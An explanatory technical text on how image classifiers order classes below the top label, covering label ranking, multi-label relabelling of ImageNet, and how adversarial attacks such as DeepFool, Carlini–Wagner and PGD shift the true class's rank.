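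A class label shows only which class ranks first, so a classifier can at best learn the order that minimizes expected position error. A high place in the score ranking then means that a class is likely to be the true one, not that it resembles the true one in general.

### Trying the labels in turn

The idea of position error comes from fault-finding. When a machine breaks down, a technician tests a ranked list of possible causes in order and stops at the real one, so the order of the causes below it doesn't matter. Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz (2007), in *On Minimizing the Position Error in Label Ranking*, also consider tests with different costs, where the loss is the total cost of all tests up to and including the successful one. It may then be better to start with a cheap test, even if the cause it checks is unlikely.

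With equal costs, the best list runs from the most to the least probable cause. Ruling out the first cause seems to leave the others in the same order, because its probability drops to zero and the rest are all divided by their sum. Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz accept this for true probabilities but object that a learning algorithm supplies only estimates. They propose removing all training examples of the label that was ruled out and training again on the rest, which they call *empirical conditioning*.

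Their illustration uses a model that splits the data once, at one value of one feature. An input falls on the side that holds 12 examples of the first class, 2 of the second and 1 of the third, so the model ranks the classes in that order. Once the first class is ruled out and its examples are removed, separating it from the others no longer matters. The best split is then elsewhere, and it puts the input on the side where the third class is more common. Choosing the original split to separate out the first class had made the model worse at ranking the other two.

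A drawback of retraining is that each round has fewer examples to learn from. Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz compared retraining with simply sorting classes by estimated probability on 18 data sets, using a decision-tree learner and a rule learner. With either learner, the average position error was lower with retraining on 13 data sets, higher on 3 and tied on 2. In a task with the 26 letters of the alphabet, retraining the tree learner lowered the correct letter's average position from 2.41 to 1.28. On an audiology data set with 24 classes, however, retraining the rule learner raised the correct class's average position from 2.39 to 3.27.

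Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz point out that these learners often estimate probabilities poorly, and the experiments included no neural networks, so the size of the gain may differ for other classifiers. The results do show that a learner's order below the top label can be worse than its training data allow. Someone who sees only a published ranking can't repair it this way, because retraining requires the training data.

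### From one choice to a whole order

Softmax gives probabilities for one choice. The *Plackett–Luce model* extends them to complete orders by repeating the choice. Clémençon and Vogel (2020), in *A Multiclass Classification Approach to Label Ranking*, set it out step by step:

1. Give every class a positive weight.
2. Draw the first place, with each class's chance equal to its weight divided by the sum of all weights.
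3. Strike out the chosen class and divide the remaining weights by their new sum.
4. Draw the next place from these new probabilities, and continue until no class is left.

The softmax outputs can serve as the weights. Suppose they are 0.6 for dog, 0.3 for fox and 0.1 for cat. If dog comes first, the remaining weights add up to 0.4, so fox comes second with probability 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and cat with probability 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The order dog, fox, cat therefore has probability 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The probabilities of the other five orders can be calculated the same way.

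| Order | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| dog, fox, cat | 0.6 × 0.3/0.4 | 0.45 |
| dog, cat, fox | 0.6 × 0.1/0.4 | 0.15 |
| fox, dog, cat | 0.3 × 0.6/0.7 | 0.26 |
| fox, cat, dog | 0.3 × 0.1/0.7 | 0.04 |
| cat, dog, fox | 0.1 × 0.6/0.9 | 0.07 |
| cat, fox, dog | 0.1 × 0.3/0.9 | 0.03 |

The score ranking is the most probable order in this model, but its probability here is below 50%. Fox ranks above cat in 75% of all draws, the same as when dog is unavailable. This reflects the model's central assumption that the odds between two classes, here three to one, do not depend on which other classes are available.

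Unlike the order, the 0.75 depends on the scores being accurate. If the network is overconfident and the right correction is to halve every logit, the weights become proportional to the square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the probability of fox with dog excluded falls from 0.75 to 0.63.

*When Softmax Fails at the Top* (Erol, Evren and colleagues, 2026) derives softmax another way, by adding independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each fixed score and picking the highest total. Each candidate's probability of being picked is then exactly its softmax output. Erol and colleagues question the assumption of Gumbel noise for networks that learn to match two altered versions of the same image, because those networks compare images with a similarity score that can't exceed 1. In one sample of high scores, a distribution with a fixed ceiling fitted much better than one without. Their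 alternative computes a candidate's weight from how far its score is from the ceiling. Higher scores still get larger weights, so the order would be unchanged, but the probabilities in the table would be different.

Clémençon and Vogel prove that every classification problem fits the Plackett–Luce model in the sense that one can always imagine a hidden random order behind each input, with the true class probabilities as weights and the observed label in first place. The proof draws the remaining places by the steps above. Because this construction works for any classification problem, it is not evidence that real photographs have such hidden orders. Orders with the lower places filled alphabetically would fit the observed labels just as well.

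### When to take the runner-up

Suppose a network scores a photograph 0.6 for dog, 0.3 for fox and 0.1 for cat, and someone then learns that "dog" is wrong. Choosing fox with 75% confidence is justified only if the scores are accurate for this photograph and the odds of fox over cat stay at three to one once dog is ruled out. Whether the odds stay the same depends on how the person learned that "dog" was wrong.

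*Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2003) discusses exactly when the odds among the remaining possibilities stay the same, which is when the message was equally likely under each of them. For the photograph, the news that "dog" is wrong must have been as likely if the animal is a fox as if it is a cat.

An inspector who checks every "dog" label and reports "right" or "wrong" satisfies this condition. The report is certain to be "wrong" whether the animal is a fox or a cat, so the odds remain three to one. The technician's search works the same way if the tests are reliable. Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition is guaranteed only when each state of the world allows exactly one of the possible messages, as with "it is a dog" and "it is not a dog".

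The rule can fail if we learn of the error from a user's complaint, because the complaint can itself be evidence about which class is correct. Foxes look like dogs, so suppose users report only 20% of the foxes labeled "dog" but 90% of the cats. Among 100 photographs with these scores, 30 show foxes and lead to 6 complaints, while 10 show cats and lead to 9. After a complaint, the animal is a cat with probability 60%, so the runner-up, fox, is the wrong choice. Fox would remain the better guess as long as users were less than three times as likely to report a cat as a fox, but its probability would be 75% only if they reported both at the same rate.

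The Monty Hall puzzle, one of Grünwald and Halpern's main examples, has the same structure. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and reveals a goat. If the car is behind door 2, he had to open door 3, but if it is behind door 1, he could have opened either door 2 or door 3. If he chooses at random in that case, he is twice as likely to open door 3 when the car is behind door 2 as when it is behind door 1, so door 2 has probability 2/3. Simply eliminating door 3 would instead give doors 1 and 2 equal probability.

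The problem can arise even when messages are true and chosen at random. In an example from *Robust Probability Updating* (2015), someone rolls a die and reveals either that the result is between 1 and 4 or that it is between 3 and 6. If both statements are true, they choose one at random with equal probability. After the message "between 1 and 4", 1 and 2 each have a probability of 1/3, while 3 and 4 each have only 1/6, because a 3 or 4 would have produced the other message half the time. A listener who overlooks this might give each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4.

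With a deliberate attack, both requirements are in doubt, since the attacker has altered the scores as well as caused the error.

### What single labels can teach about the order

Standard training never compares the predicted order of the wrong classes with a correct order. For a photograph with the label "dog", the cross-entropy loss depends only on the softmax output for "dog". Outputs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for dog, fox and cat give a loss of 0.74 bits, and so do outputs of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The order affects the loss only on average over similar photographs with different labels. Clémençon and Vogel note that the data contain no correct orders, so nobody can directly calculate how far a predicted order is from the right one.

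They nevertheless show that a learner can recover the right order from single labels, which is the best reason to treat a ranking as a prediction. Their method, like ranking by pairwise comparison, trains one model per pair of classes. A class's place is one plus the number of pairwise contests it loses. If every model picks the more probable class of its pair, these places form the exact order of the true class probabilities. The proof bounds the chance that any part of the order is wrong for a new input, given three conditions:

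- Near-ties between two classes are rare.
- The models come from a family of limited complexity.
- For every input, the probabilities of any two classes add up to more than some fixed positive number.

If the family also contains the best model for each pair, the bound shrinks towards zero as the number of training examples grows. When there are no near-ties between classes, doubling the data roughly halves the bound, but as near-ties become more frequent, halving it can take eight times as much data or more.

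The condition on pairs of classes is demanding because it allows at most one class to be nearly impossible for any given input. A clear photograph of a dog violates it if there are at least two other classes, since those are all nearly impossible. With hundreds of classes, almost every photograph violates it. Also, the theorem applies to pairwise models, not to a softmax network trained on all classes at once. It shows that single labels can contain enough information to recover an order, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular network recovers it.

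Clémençon and Vogel also tested their method on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. It put the correct digit first in 94.3% of cases and in the first five in 99.7%. Sorting by the probabilities from a standard softmax model without hidden layers gave 92.4% and 99.5%. These figures measure position error, so reordering the nine wrong digits below a correct top label would not change them. Clémençon and Vogel could measure the distance to the right order only in simulations, where they had set the class probabilities themselves.

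With ordinary labelled data, we can check a classifier's ranking below the top label only when the top label is wrong. We can then see whether the network ranked the true class second, as ResNet-50 does fairly often when it makes errors on Places365.

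## The multi-label view: several classes can be correct at once

In ordinary labelled data, each image has a single label, its annotated class. Checking a ranking against this data assumes that any other top label is wrong. This assumption fails for many photographs, because they show several objects or because one object fits several class names. Classification is *multi-label* when several labels can be correct for one input. If a data set is in fact multi-label, the class with a high second score may also be correct, and its high score is then not a mistake.

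### Real content in second place

ImageNet, the standard collection for testing image classifiers, gives each photograph one label from 1,000 classes. One picture labeled "harvester" also shows hay. Brama, Dery and Grinshpoun (2022), in *Evaluation of Neural Networks defenses and attacks using NDCG and reciprocal rank*, report that the classifier VGG19 ranked "harvester" first and "hay" second. After an attack on the image, it ranked "hay" first. This would usually be counted as a successful attack, even though "hay" is also a correct label.

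*Advancing Image Classification with Discrete Diffusion Classification Modeling* (Belhasin, Golan and colleagues, 2025) describes an ImageNet photograph of a spider web with a car mirror behind it. A standard ResNet-50 assigned nearly 100% probability to "car mirror". Because the annotated class is "spider web", this counts as a confident error even though the mirror is in the photograph. The paper's proposed classifier, which refines its probabilities over several steps, also ranked a class other than "spider web" first, but it still assigned "spider web" a substantial probability.

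*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) gives better evidence than individual examples do of how often an image has more than one correct class. Experts compared an ImageNet image's given label with the class a model ranked highest among the others, which is the runner-up when the model's top class matches the given label. They judged both labels correct for 13.1% of the images that an automatic check had flagged as suspicious, and for 9.1% of a sample that it had not flagged.

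Some of ImageNet's classes are near-duplicates, such as "laptop" and "notebook". If "notebook" always followed "laptop" in the ranking, the second-ranked class would be correct but add no information beyond the top label.

### How many images have several correct labels

ImageNet's makers searched the internet for pictures of each class and asked annotators whether that class was present in each picture. The annotators did not compare the proposed label with alternatives. Four groups of researchers have since re-examined the 50,000 photographs in the validation set, which most papers use for testing.

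In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected candidate labels from six models. They kept the original label wherever all the models agreed with it, and showed the other 24,889 images to crowd workers, with five people judging each candidate. The new labels, named ReaL for "reassessed labels", cover 46,837 images and leave the other 3,163 without a label.

In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) took ten images per class, showed annotators a short list of candidate labels, and asked them to choose one for each distinct object. Shankar and colleagues (2020) relied on experts instead, gathering the predictions of 70 models and having a panel of three review every distinct prediction, according to *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022).

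In the latest attempt, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (August 2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues trained seven annotators to draw a box around every object of an ImageNet class that a viewer notices immediately. The rates below come from their comparison.

| Study | Images covered | Judges | Images with several correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 | crowd workers | 14.9% |
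| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | experts | 18.3% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | crowd workers | 21.6% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | trained annotators | 33.3% |

The rates differ mainly because the studies count different things. Volkov and colleagues attribute their high figure to their first instructions, which asked for every visible object. They dropped those instructions because some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide, so the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) report in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* that Shankar and colleagues also arrived at 30.0% in a separate sample of 1,000 images. The correct rate depends on how small or marginal an object can be and still count.

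Volkov and colleagues also found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet class. Their annotators are not wildlife experts, and a second round of checks is still under way. Most researchers still test on the original labels.

### How many apparent errors are real

Vasudevan and colleagues examined every apparent mistake that a very large network made on the 20,000 images from Shankar's study. The labels already allowed several correct answers, and the network's predictions matched them 96.3% of the time, which left 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five reviewers found that in 298 of these (44%), the prediction was correct, the case was unclear, or the image's original label was faulty. For example, the network had labelled a yellow car as a taxi. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up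 its taxis, and confirmed that the car was one.

The figures from Volkov and colleagues allow a similar estimate for ordinary single-label testing. Their strongest network, EVA-02, disagreed with the original label on about 4,170 of the 48,114 images that show at least one ImageNet class. In about 1,400 of these cases, the original label was wrong and EVA-02's top label was valid. Both labels were valid in at most another 1,400. So between a third and two thirds of its apparent errors were correct answers.

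EVA-02's accuracy hardly changed with the new labels, rising from 91.33% to 91.38%, even though well over a thousand of its predictions that matched wrong original labels now counted as errors. A model can therefore have similar accuracy on two sets of labels while the images counted as errors differ greatly.

### Marking where the correct classes end

If a network ranks the classes harvester, hay, barn, dog, the picture might show a harvester and hay or only a harvester. Calibrated label ranking, the method by Fürnkranz and colleagues mentioned earlier, marks the boundary between correct and incorrect classes with an artificial label, here called the cut. The prediction harvester, hay, *cut*, barn, dog means that the picture shows a harvester and hay but no barn or dog.

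The artificial label takes part in training like any other. A complete annotation of this picture supplies eight pairwise preferences:

- Harvester and hay each rank above barn and dog (four preferences).
- Harvester and hay rank above the cut (two).
- The cut ranks above barn and dog (two).

It doesn't rank harvester against hay, or barn against dog. With one model per pair of labels, the model that compares "hay" with the cut can train on every picture, because each picture either shows hay or doesn't, so this model is a yes/no classifier for hay. The method combines a yes/no classifier for every class with the usual comparisons between classes, and the votes of all the models determine both the order of the classes and the position of the cut.

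Ordinary ImageNet labels would be poor training data for learning the cut between correct and incorrect classes. If an image plainly shows hay but its only label is "harvester", the training data place hay below the cut.

### Scores that compete and scores that do not

Softmax outputs add up to 1 across all the classes, so "harvester" and "hay" can't both get 0.9. The *sigmoid* function converts each logit z separately, into 1/(1 + exp(−z)), so the outputs don't have to add up to 1. This is the same as applying softmax to two labels, the class itself and an artificial label whose logit is fixed at 0. The threshold is therefore a logit of 0, above which a class's output is greater than 0.5.

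| Class | Logit | Softmax | Sigmoid | Sigmoid after subtracting 6 from every logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harvester | 4 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| hay | 3 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| barn | −3 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| dog | −5 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The order of the classes is the same in every column. Subtracting 6 from all the logits leaves the softmax outputs unchanged, but the sigmoid outputs go from indicating that both are present to indicating that probably neither is. Neither softmax outputs nor a ranking without a cutoff can show this difference.

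Because softmax makes classes compete, a network can also give nearly all the probability to one of two visible objects. Logits of 10 for "car mirror" and 5 for "spider web" become 99.3% and 0.7% after softmax, but sigmoid outputs for the same logits would both exceed 99%. A tiny softmax probability for "spider web" is therefore weak evidence that the network failed to detect the web.

Replacing softmax with sigmoid is not enough if each training image still has only one label. Suppose annotators label half of the pictures that show both a harvester and hay as "harvester" and the other half as "hay". The sigmoid outputs with the lowest loss are then 0.5 and 0.5, as with softmax, because each output estimates how often annotators choose that class. For both outputs to approach 1, the training labels must list both objects.

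Beyer and colleagues tried sigmoid outputs with ImageNet's single labels, and ResNet-50's accuracy on the ReaL labels rose by 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points, depending on training length. This accuracy measures only the top-ranked class, so it doesn't show whether the rest of the ranking improved.

### Whether single-label networks rank all the correct classes high

Beyer and colleagues also checked how often a network's second and third predictions were valid labels. These predictions were much less accurate than the first, but far better than chance. Some of the drop is unavoidable, because if an image has only one valid label and the first prediction is right, the second must be wrong. Networks with more accurate first predictions also had more accurate second and third ones.

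Anzaku and colleagues tested 315 networks, mostly by giving each network as many guesses as the image had valid labels. This test could be too easy, because a network that recognises a desk might guess "monitor" only because the two often appear together. So the researchers also cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and placed two to nine of them at random on a black background. The networks could still name several of the objects, but the median scores were lower than on real photographs.

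On these artificial pictures, the networks with the highest top-1 accuracy were not the best at finding several objects. One network ranked 69th by top-1 accuracy but sixth by the multi-label score. Beyer and colleagues' correlation covers networks of very different quality, so it can hold even if the two measures rank the best networks very differently.

The scores are hard to interpret. The formula that Anzaku and colleagues give counts agreement over all 1,000 classes, so a network that missed all nine objects in a picture would still score above 98%. Their best network scored 74.5% on the artificial pictures, which means they must have calculated the results differently. The order of the networks is more informative than the percentages.

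### What it means to find the annotated class in second place

Suppose that every photograph shows exactly two objects, that a network always ranks those two classes first and second, and that annotators pick one of them by tossing a coin. The network's top-1 accuracy is 50% and its top-2 accuracy is 100%, but it has made no errors, because its top class is always in the photograph. When the annotator did not pick that class, they picked the second-ranked one. The usual reading of these figures, that the second-ranked class corrects every error, is therefore wrong here.

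In real data, the top label may differ from the annotated class because the classifier is wrong or because both labels are correct. Counting both kinds of disagreement as errors can overstate how often the second-ranked label corrects a mistake. Suppose the top label differs from the annotated class in 240 photographs, and the annotated class ranks second in 120 of them, or half. If the top label is also valid in 80 of the 240, and the annotated class ranks second in 60 of those 80, then 160 errors remain. The second-ranked label corrects 60 of them, or 37.5%.

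The same mixture affects leakage in bits. Let Y be the annotated class and V the set of all classes that are correct for the image. With T for the top label and R for the ranking, as before,

I(Y; R | T) ≤ I(V; R | T) + I(Y; R | T, V).

The first term on the right is the information the ranking adds about the content of the picture, and the second is the information it adds about which correct class the annotator chose. If the annotator chooses by coin toss, the second term is zero, but real annotators' choices are partly predictable.

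Beyer and colleagues demonstrated this with an imaginary classifier that picks at random from all the correct labels for an image. On images labelled "desktop computer", which usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, it would match the annotated class 29.9% of the time. Two of the strongest real networks did so 71.1% of the time. A network could beat the imaginary classifier on one class by favouring that class, but the best networks outperformed it across the 253 ambiguous classes in the study. They had evidently learned patterns in how ImageNet was labelled. The top label therefore contains information about the annotator's choice, but this comparison does not measure how much the rest of the ranking adds.

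Wrong labels can distort the figures in the opposite direction. If a photograph of a school bus is labelled "passenger car" (a railway carriage), a good network may rank that class far down. The usual count records this as a deep error, although the ranking is right.

It is better to count the top label as an error only if it is not one of the correct classes, and then to record the rank of the highest-ranked correct class. The Places365 figures given earlier count every top label other than the annotated scene as an error, so the 67% of ResNet-50's errors with the annotated scene in places 2 to 5 may include pictures that the network labelled correctly.

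Whether the distinction matters also depends on why someone is reading the ranking. When the top label is correct, a second object in the ranking still leaks information about what a private photograph shows, but it doesn't help someone who wants to fix the classifier's mistakes, because the classifier hasn't made one.

### Look-alikes that exclude each other

The multi-label explanation fails when two classes look similar but can't both be true of the same object. In another example from Brama and colleagues, VGG19 ranked "green snake" first and "green mamba" second on the original photograph of a green snake, and an attack moved "green mamba" to the top. The second-ranked class also moved to the top in the harvester and hay example, but one snake can't belong to both classes, so the new top label is false. If "green snake" is now second, choosing it corrects a real error.

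The ranking alone can't show whether two high-scoring classes are both correct or are competing guesses. A reader also has to know which classes can be true together, which is often clear from their names. A softmax split of 0.6 and 0.4 between two snake species indicates uncertainty about the species, while the same split between harvester and hay may only reflect how often annotators choose each label.

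After the review by Vasudevan and colleagues removed predictions wrongly counted as errors, 378 mistakes remained. Of these, 64.0% were confusions between a correct class and a similar but mutually exclusive one, such as two breeds of large white dog. In another 14.3%, the network named a class similar to an object that has no ImageNet class of its own. For example, one photograph labeled "syringe" also shows a chinchilla, which the network called a hamster. Reading further down the ranking might lead to "syringe", but it cannot identify the chinchilla, because no class exists for it.

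Relabelling is also least reliable for look-alikes. Beyer and colleagues counted the original ImageNet label as a sixth opinion on animals, because telling species apart often requires an expert. Volkov and colleagues found a photograph of a sidewinder, an American rattlesnake, labelled "Saharan horned viper". The two snakes look almost identical to non-experts, and the annotators identified this one by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. If a network ranks "sidewinder" first and "Saharan horned viper" second, scoring against the original label counts the correct first choice as an error and the wrong second choice as a successful recovery of the true class.

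## Where different attacks leave the true class

After an attack changes a correct top label, the true class can rank anywhere from second to last, depending on how the attack works and when it stops. In the simplest case, a photograph has one correct label, and the network ranks it first before the attack. If the attack stops as soon as the top label changes, a short proof shows that the true class is almost always second. Attacks that continue past that point can push it down hundreds of places.

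### A proof for attacks that stop at the boundary

Write z_i(x) for the logit of class i on input x, and y for the true class. The lead of the true class over its strongest rival is

g(x) = z_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of z_j(x).

The lead g is positive where the network classifies correctly, zero where the true class ties for first, and negative where another class is ahead. Suppose the attacker changes the image gradually and stops as soon as g is no longer positive.

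1. The logits of ordinary networks are continuous, so a tiny change in the image changes them only slightly. The lead g is then continuous as well.
2. A continuous quantity cannot go from positive to negative without passing through zero. At the first point outside the region, g is therefore exactly zero, and the true class ties for first place with at least one other class.
3. If only one class shares the tie, all the others trail by some gap, and by continuity they still trail just beyond the boundary. Once the tied class moves ahead, the true class is second.

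In a three-way tie, the true class could drop to third. Such ties are rare for the same reason that points where three countries meet are rarer than points on a border between two. Near-ties matter more in practice. Suppose the third-ranked class trails by m logits at the boundary, and no difference between two logits changes by more than L per unit of distance. Then the true class is guaranteed to stay above that class only for a distance of m/L beyond the boundary.

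A minimal attack always meets the proof's condition. Its attacked image is the point outside the true class's region that is nearest to the original. Every other point on the straight line between the two images is closer to the original, so the network classifies all of those points correctly and the line leaves the region only at its end.

The proof applies to whichever class the network ranked first before the attack. If that class was wrong, it ends up second, and the true class could have any other rank, including first.

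### The nearest boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, designed an attack that approximates the minimal change. In a linear classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so the boundary between the true class y and another class k is flat. Its distance from the image is

|z_k − z_y| / ‖w_k − w_y‖,

where w_k and w_y are the two classes' weights and the double bars stand for length. DeepFool computes this distance for every class and moves the image straight to the nearest boundary. A deep network isn't linear, so the attack uses a linear approximation around the current image, takes a step, and repeats until the label changes. It also lengthens the change by 2% to carry the image across the boundary.

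The class with the nearest boundary is not always the runner-up. Suppose fox, the true class, leads dog by 2 logits and cat by 3, and its weight vector differs from dog's by a vector of length 4 and from cat's by one of length 10. The dog boundary is then 0.5 away and the cat boundary 0.3, so DeepFool moves the image towards cat. The extra 2% brings the move to 0.306, which is too short to reach the dog boundary, so fox stays above dog. Cat rises from third place to first, and fox drops to second. In a linear classifier, the true class can fall below second only if another boundary is at most 2% farther away than the nearest one.

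That guarantee does not hold for deep networks, because a step based on an approximation can go well past the boundary, though this seems to happen rarely. In *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020) ran DeepFool against four networks on 10,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. The original label never fell below third place, and in almost every case the first and second labels swapped.

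### When the attacker chooses the target

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built another small-change attack, this time for a chosen target label t. It minimises

(size of the change) + c × max(max over i ≠ t of z_i − z_t, −κ),

where c balances the two terms. The second term is known as the *margin loss*. With κ at zero, which Carlini and Wagner used for their own attacks, the margin loss reaches zero once the target ranks first. From then on, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains, the attack only reduces the distance to the original image, which brings the image back to the edge of the target's region.

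A positive κ requires the target's logit to exceed every other logit by at least κ. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) notes that such high-confidence examples generally lie further from the decision boundary. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that any slight further change to an example made with κ at zero may undo the misclassification.

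The proof guarantees less when the attacker chooses the target class. The attack ends where the target ties with the highest of the other classes, which may not be the true class. Suppose the true class is fox and, after the image moves a distance d, the logits are 4 − 2d for fox, 2 for dog and 2d − 4 for horse. Fox leads until d = 1, then dog leads until d = 3. An attack aimed at "horse" stops at d = 3, where horse and dog tie at 2 and fox has fallen to −2. Fox is now third, and with more classes it could be lower. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) illustrates the same situation, with other classes' regions lying between those of the original and new labels.

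Unlikely targets probably make this more common, because they require longer moves, which have more room to cross other regions. On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average Euclidean distance of 0.32 when any wrong label would do, 0.96 for an average target and 2.22, about seven times as far, for the least likely one.

In what Carlini and Wagner call the "best case", the attacker tries every wrong class and keeps the smallest change. This is again a minimal untargeted attack, so the true class should be second. Mopuri and colleagues found that their version of the attack behaved much like this best case. But a higher learning rate pushed the original label further down the ranking and made the distortion more visible, so you can't tell from an attack's name alone where it leaves the true class.

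### What each loss pushes on

Many attacks set a fixed limit on how much the image can change instead of looking for the smallest change that alters the label. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) does this in small steps. Each step moves every pixel up or down by the same amount, following the sign of the loss's gradient, and then trims the total change to the limit. PGD can continue long after the label has changed, so the loss largely determines where the true class ends up in the ranking.

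For an image of class y, the cross-entropy loss (here with natural logarithms) is

L = −ln p_y = −z_y + ln Σ exp(z_j),

where p_y is the softmax output for the true class. Its derivatives are the training pushes described earlier with their signs reversed. An untargeted attack increases L, so it pushes the true class down with strength 1 − p_y and every other class up with strength p_j. The table shows these pushes for an invented photograph of a fox, before and after "dog" takes first place.

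| Class | Softmax before | Push before | Softmax after | Push after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox (true) | 0.66 | −0.34 | 0.08 | −0.92 |
| dog | 0.24 | +0.24 | 0.90 | +0.90 |
| cat | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.01 | +0.01 |
| horse | 0.01 | +0.01 | 0.01 | +0.01 |

The downward push on "fox" nearly triples after the attack succeeds, and it approaches 1 as the probability of "fox" approaches zero. The loss still rewards lowering the score for "fox" when "fox" already ranks second or tenth.

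A targeted attack reduces −ln p_t instead. It pushes the target up with strength 1 − p_t and every other class down with strength equal to that class's own probability. If the target is "horse" and the true class is "fox", the push on "fox" is 0.66 at the start. When "horse" has reached 0.95 and "fox" is at 0.03, the push on "fox" is only 0.03, so the loss has nearly stopped acting on the true class.

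PGD weakens this effect because it uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so the image moves a full step even when the gradient is small, and the relative sizes of the pushes matter. In the example, "fox" would still receive 0.03 of a total downward push of 0.05. A true class that is still among the highest-scoring non-target classes therefore keeps falling, while one far behind them receives almost no direct push. The derivatives are only part of the explanation, because attackers change pixels, not logits. Pixel changes that raise "horse" may also lower "fox" as a side effect.

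An untargeted attack can also use a margin loss, the lead g from the proof. This loss pushes the true class down and its strongest rival up with equal strength, and applies no push to the other classes. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) contrasts this with "class drift", in which a loss that depends only on the true class lowers its probability without determining which class gains. If the margin loss has a floor at zero, its gradient vanishes once the label changes, and the true class stops falling.

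According to *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022), researchers originally adopted the margin loss because Carlini and Wagner observed that the gradient of cross-entropy can vanish. For example, in the formula above, if a network gives the true class a probability of 0.9999, the untargeted push on that class is only 0.0001.

A high cross-entropy loss doesn't guarantee that the predicted label changes. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares two altered versions of one CIFAR-10 image. In the first, the true class has a probability of 30.25%, which gives a loss of 1.196, but it still ranks first because the next class has only 20.24%. In the second, the true class has a probability of 34.74% and the loss is lower, at 1.057, but the attack succeeds because another class has 57.45%. The true class ranks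 second in that version, far ahead of the third class at 1.37%.

### Measuring how far the true class falls

The usual measure of an attack is its *fooling rate*, the share of images whose top label it changes. Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, proposed two further measures:

- *Old label's new rank* is the place, after the attack, of the label that was first before it.
- *New label's old rank* is the place, before the attack, of the label that is first after it.

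In the earlier example, where an attack changed "green snake" to "green mamba", the new label's old rank is 2. Brama and colleagues contrast this with an attack that changed "green snake" to "baseball", whose old rank was 117. The fooling rate counts both attacks equally. Finding where "green snake" ranks after each attack requires a different measure, the old label's new rank, which equals the true-class rank after the attack whenever the original label was correct.

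Mopuri and colleagues extended the fooling rate to a *fooling rate at K*, the share of images whose original predicted label falls out of the top K after the attack. At K = 1, it is the ordinary fooling rate. If the network classified all the images correctly before the attack, it is also 100% minus the top-K accuracy after the attack.

Brama and Grinshpoun (2020), in *Heat and Blur*, adapted a measure from search engines, *normalised discounted cumulative gain* (NDCG), and Brama and colleagues later refined it. The ranking of the clean image serves as the ideal list. Each class gets a relevance, rel, based on its clean logit, or zero if its clean probability was negligible. After the attack, the class in place i contributes

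(2^rel − 1) / log2(1 + i),

so relevant classes count for less the further they fall. Dividing the sum by the sum for the clean ranking gives 1 when nothing has changed. Brama and colleagues illustrate the measure with a photograph of a toy poodle.

| Version of the image | Top label | Place of "toy poodle" | NDCG, first place only | NDCG, first 12 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | toy poodle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
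| After an untargeted attack | miniature poodle | 2 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| After a targeted attack | snowmobile | 11 | 0 | 0.433 |

NDCG measures how much an attack disturbs the original ranking, not how well it hides the true class. The untargeted attack succeeded but still scores 0.977, because "miniature poodle" had been nearly as relevant as "toy poodle" before the attack.

*Reciprocal rank*, which is one divided by the true class's place, measures leakage more directly. Brama and colleagues use a variant that also rewards confidence, (1 + P)/(1 + R), where R is the true class's place and P is its probability. The score is zero if the true class falls outside the first few places. A true class in second place always scores between 1/3 and 1/2. For the toy poodle after the untargeted attack, P is 0.428 and the score is 0.476.

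Brama and colleagues tested five attacks on the ImageNet classifier VGG19, using about 550 pairs of clean and attacked images for each. The untargeted attacks mainly changed which class ranked first, and their NDCG levelled off at around 0.7 further down the list, whereas targeted attacks lowered NDCG throughout the first ten places. They conclude from the two measures that the true class was often still in the first five even when the new top label was badly wrong.

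### Three losses, one network

Ganeshan and colleagues directly tested the gradient argument by attacking ResNet-152, an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes, with versions of PGD that differed only in their loss. Each version took five steps and could change a pixel by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The averages cover only images whose label changed.

| Loss | Fooling rate | Mean new rank of the old label | Mean old rank of the new label |
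|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted cross-entropy | 99.5% | 247 | 21 |
| Margin loss | 99.6% | 22 | 5 |
| Cross-entropy towards the least likely class | 88.2% | 90 | 594 |

The first two attacks have the same fooling rate, but the untargeted cross-entropy attack pushed the old label more than ten times as far down the ranking. Targeted cross-entropy falls between them, as expected from the gradients. The three losses had the same order on the other networks in the study. With untargeted cross-entropy, the new label had usually ranked fairly high before the attack, so a plausible new label is not evidence that the old one still ranks just below it.

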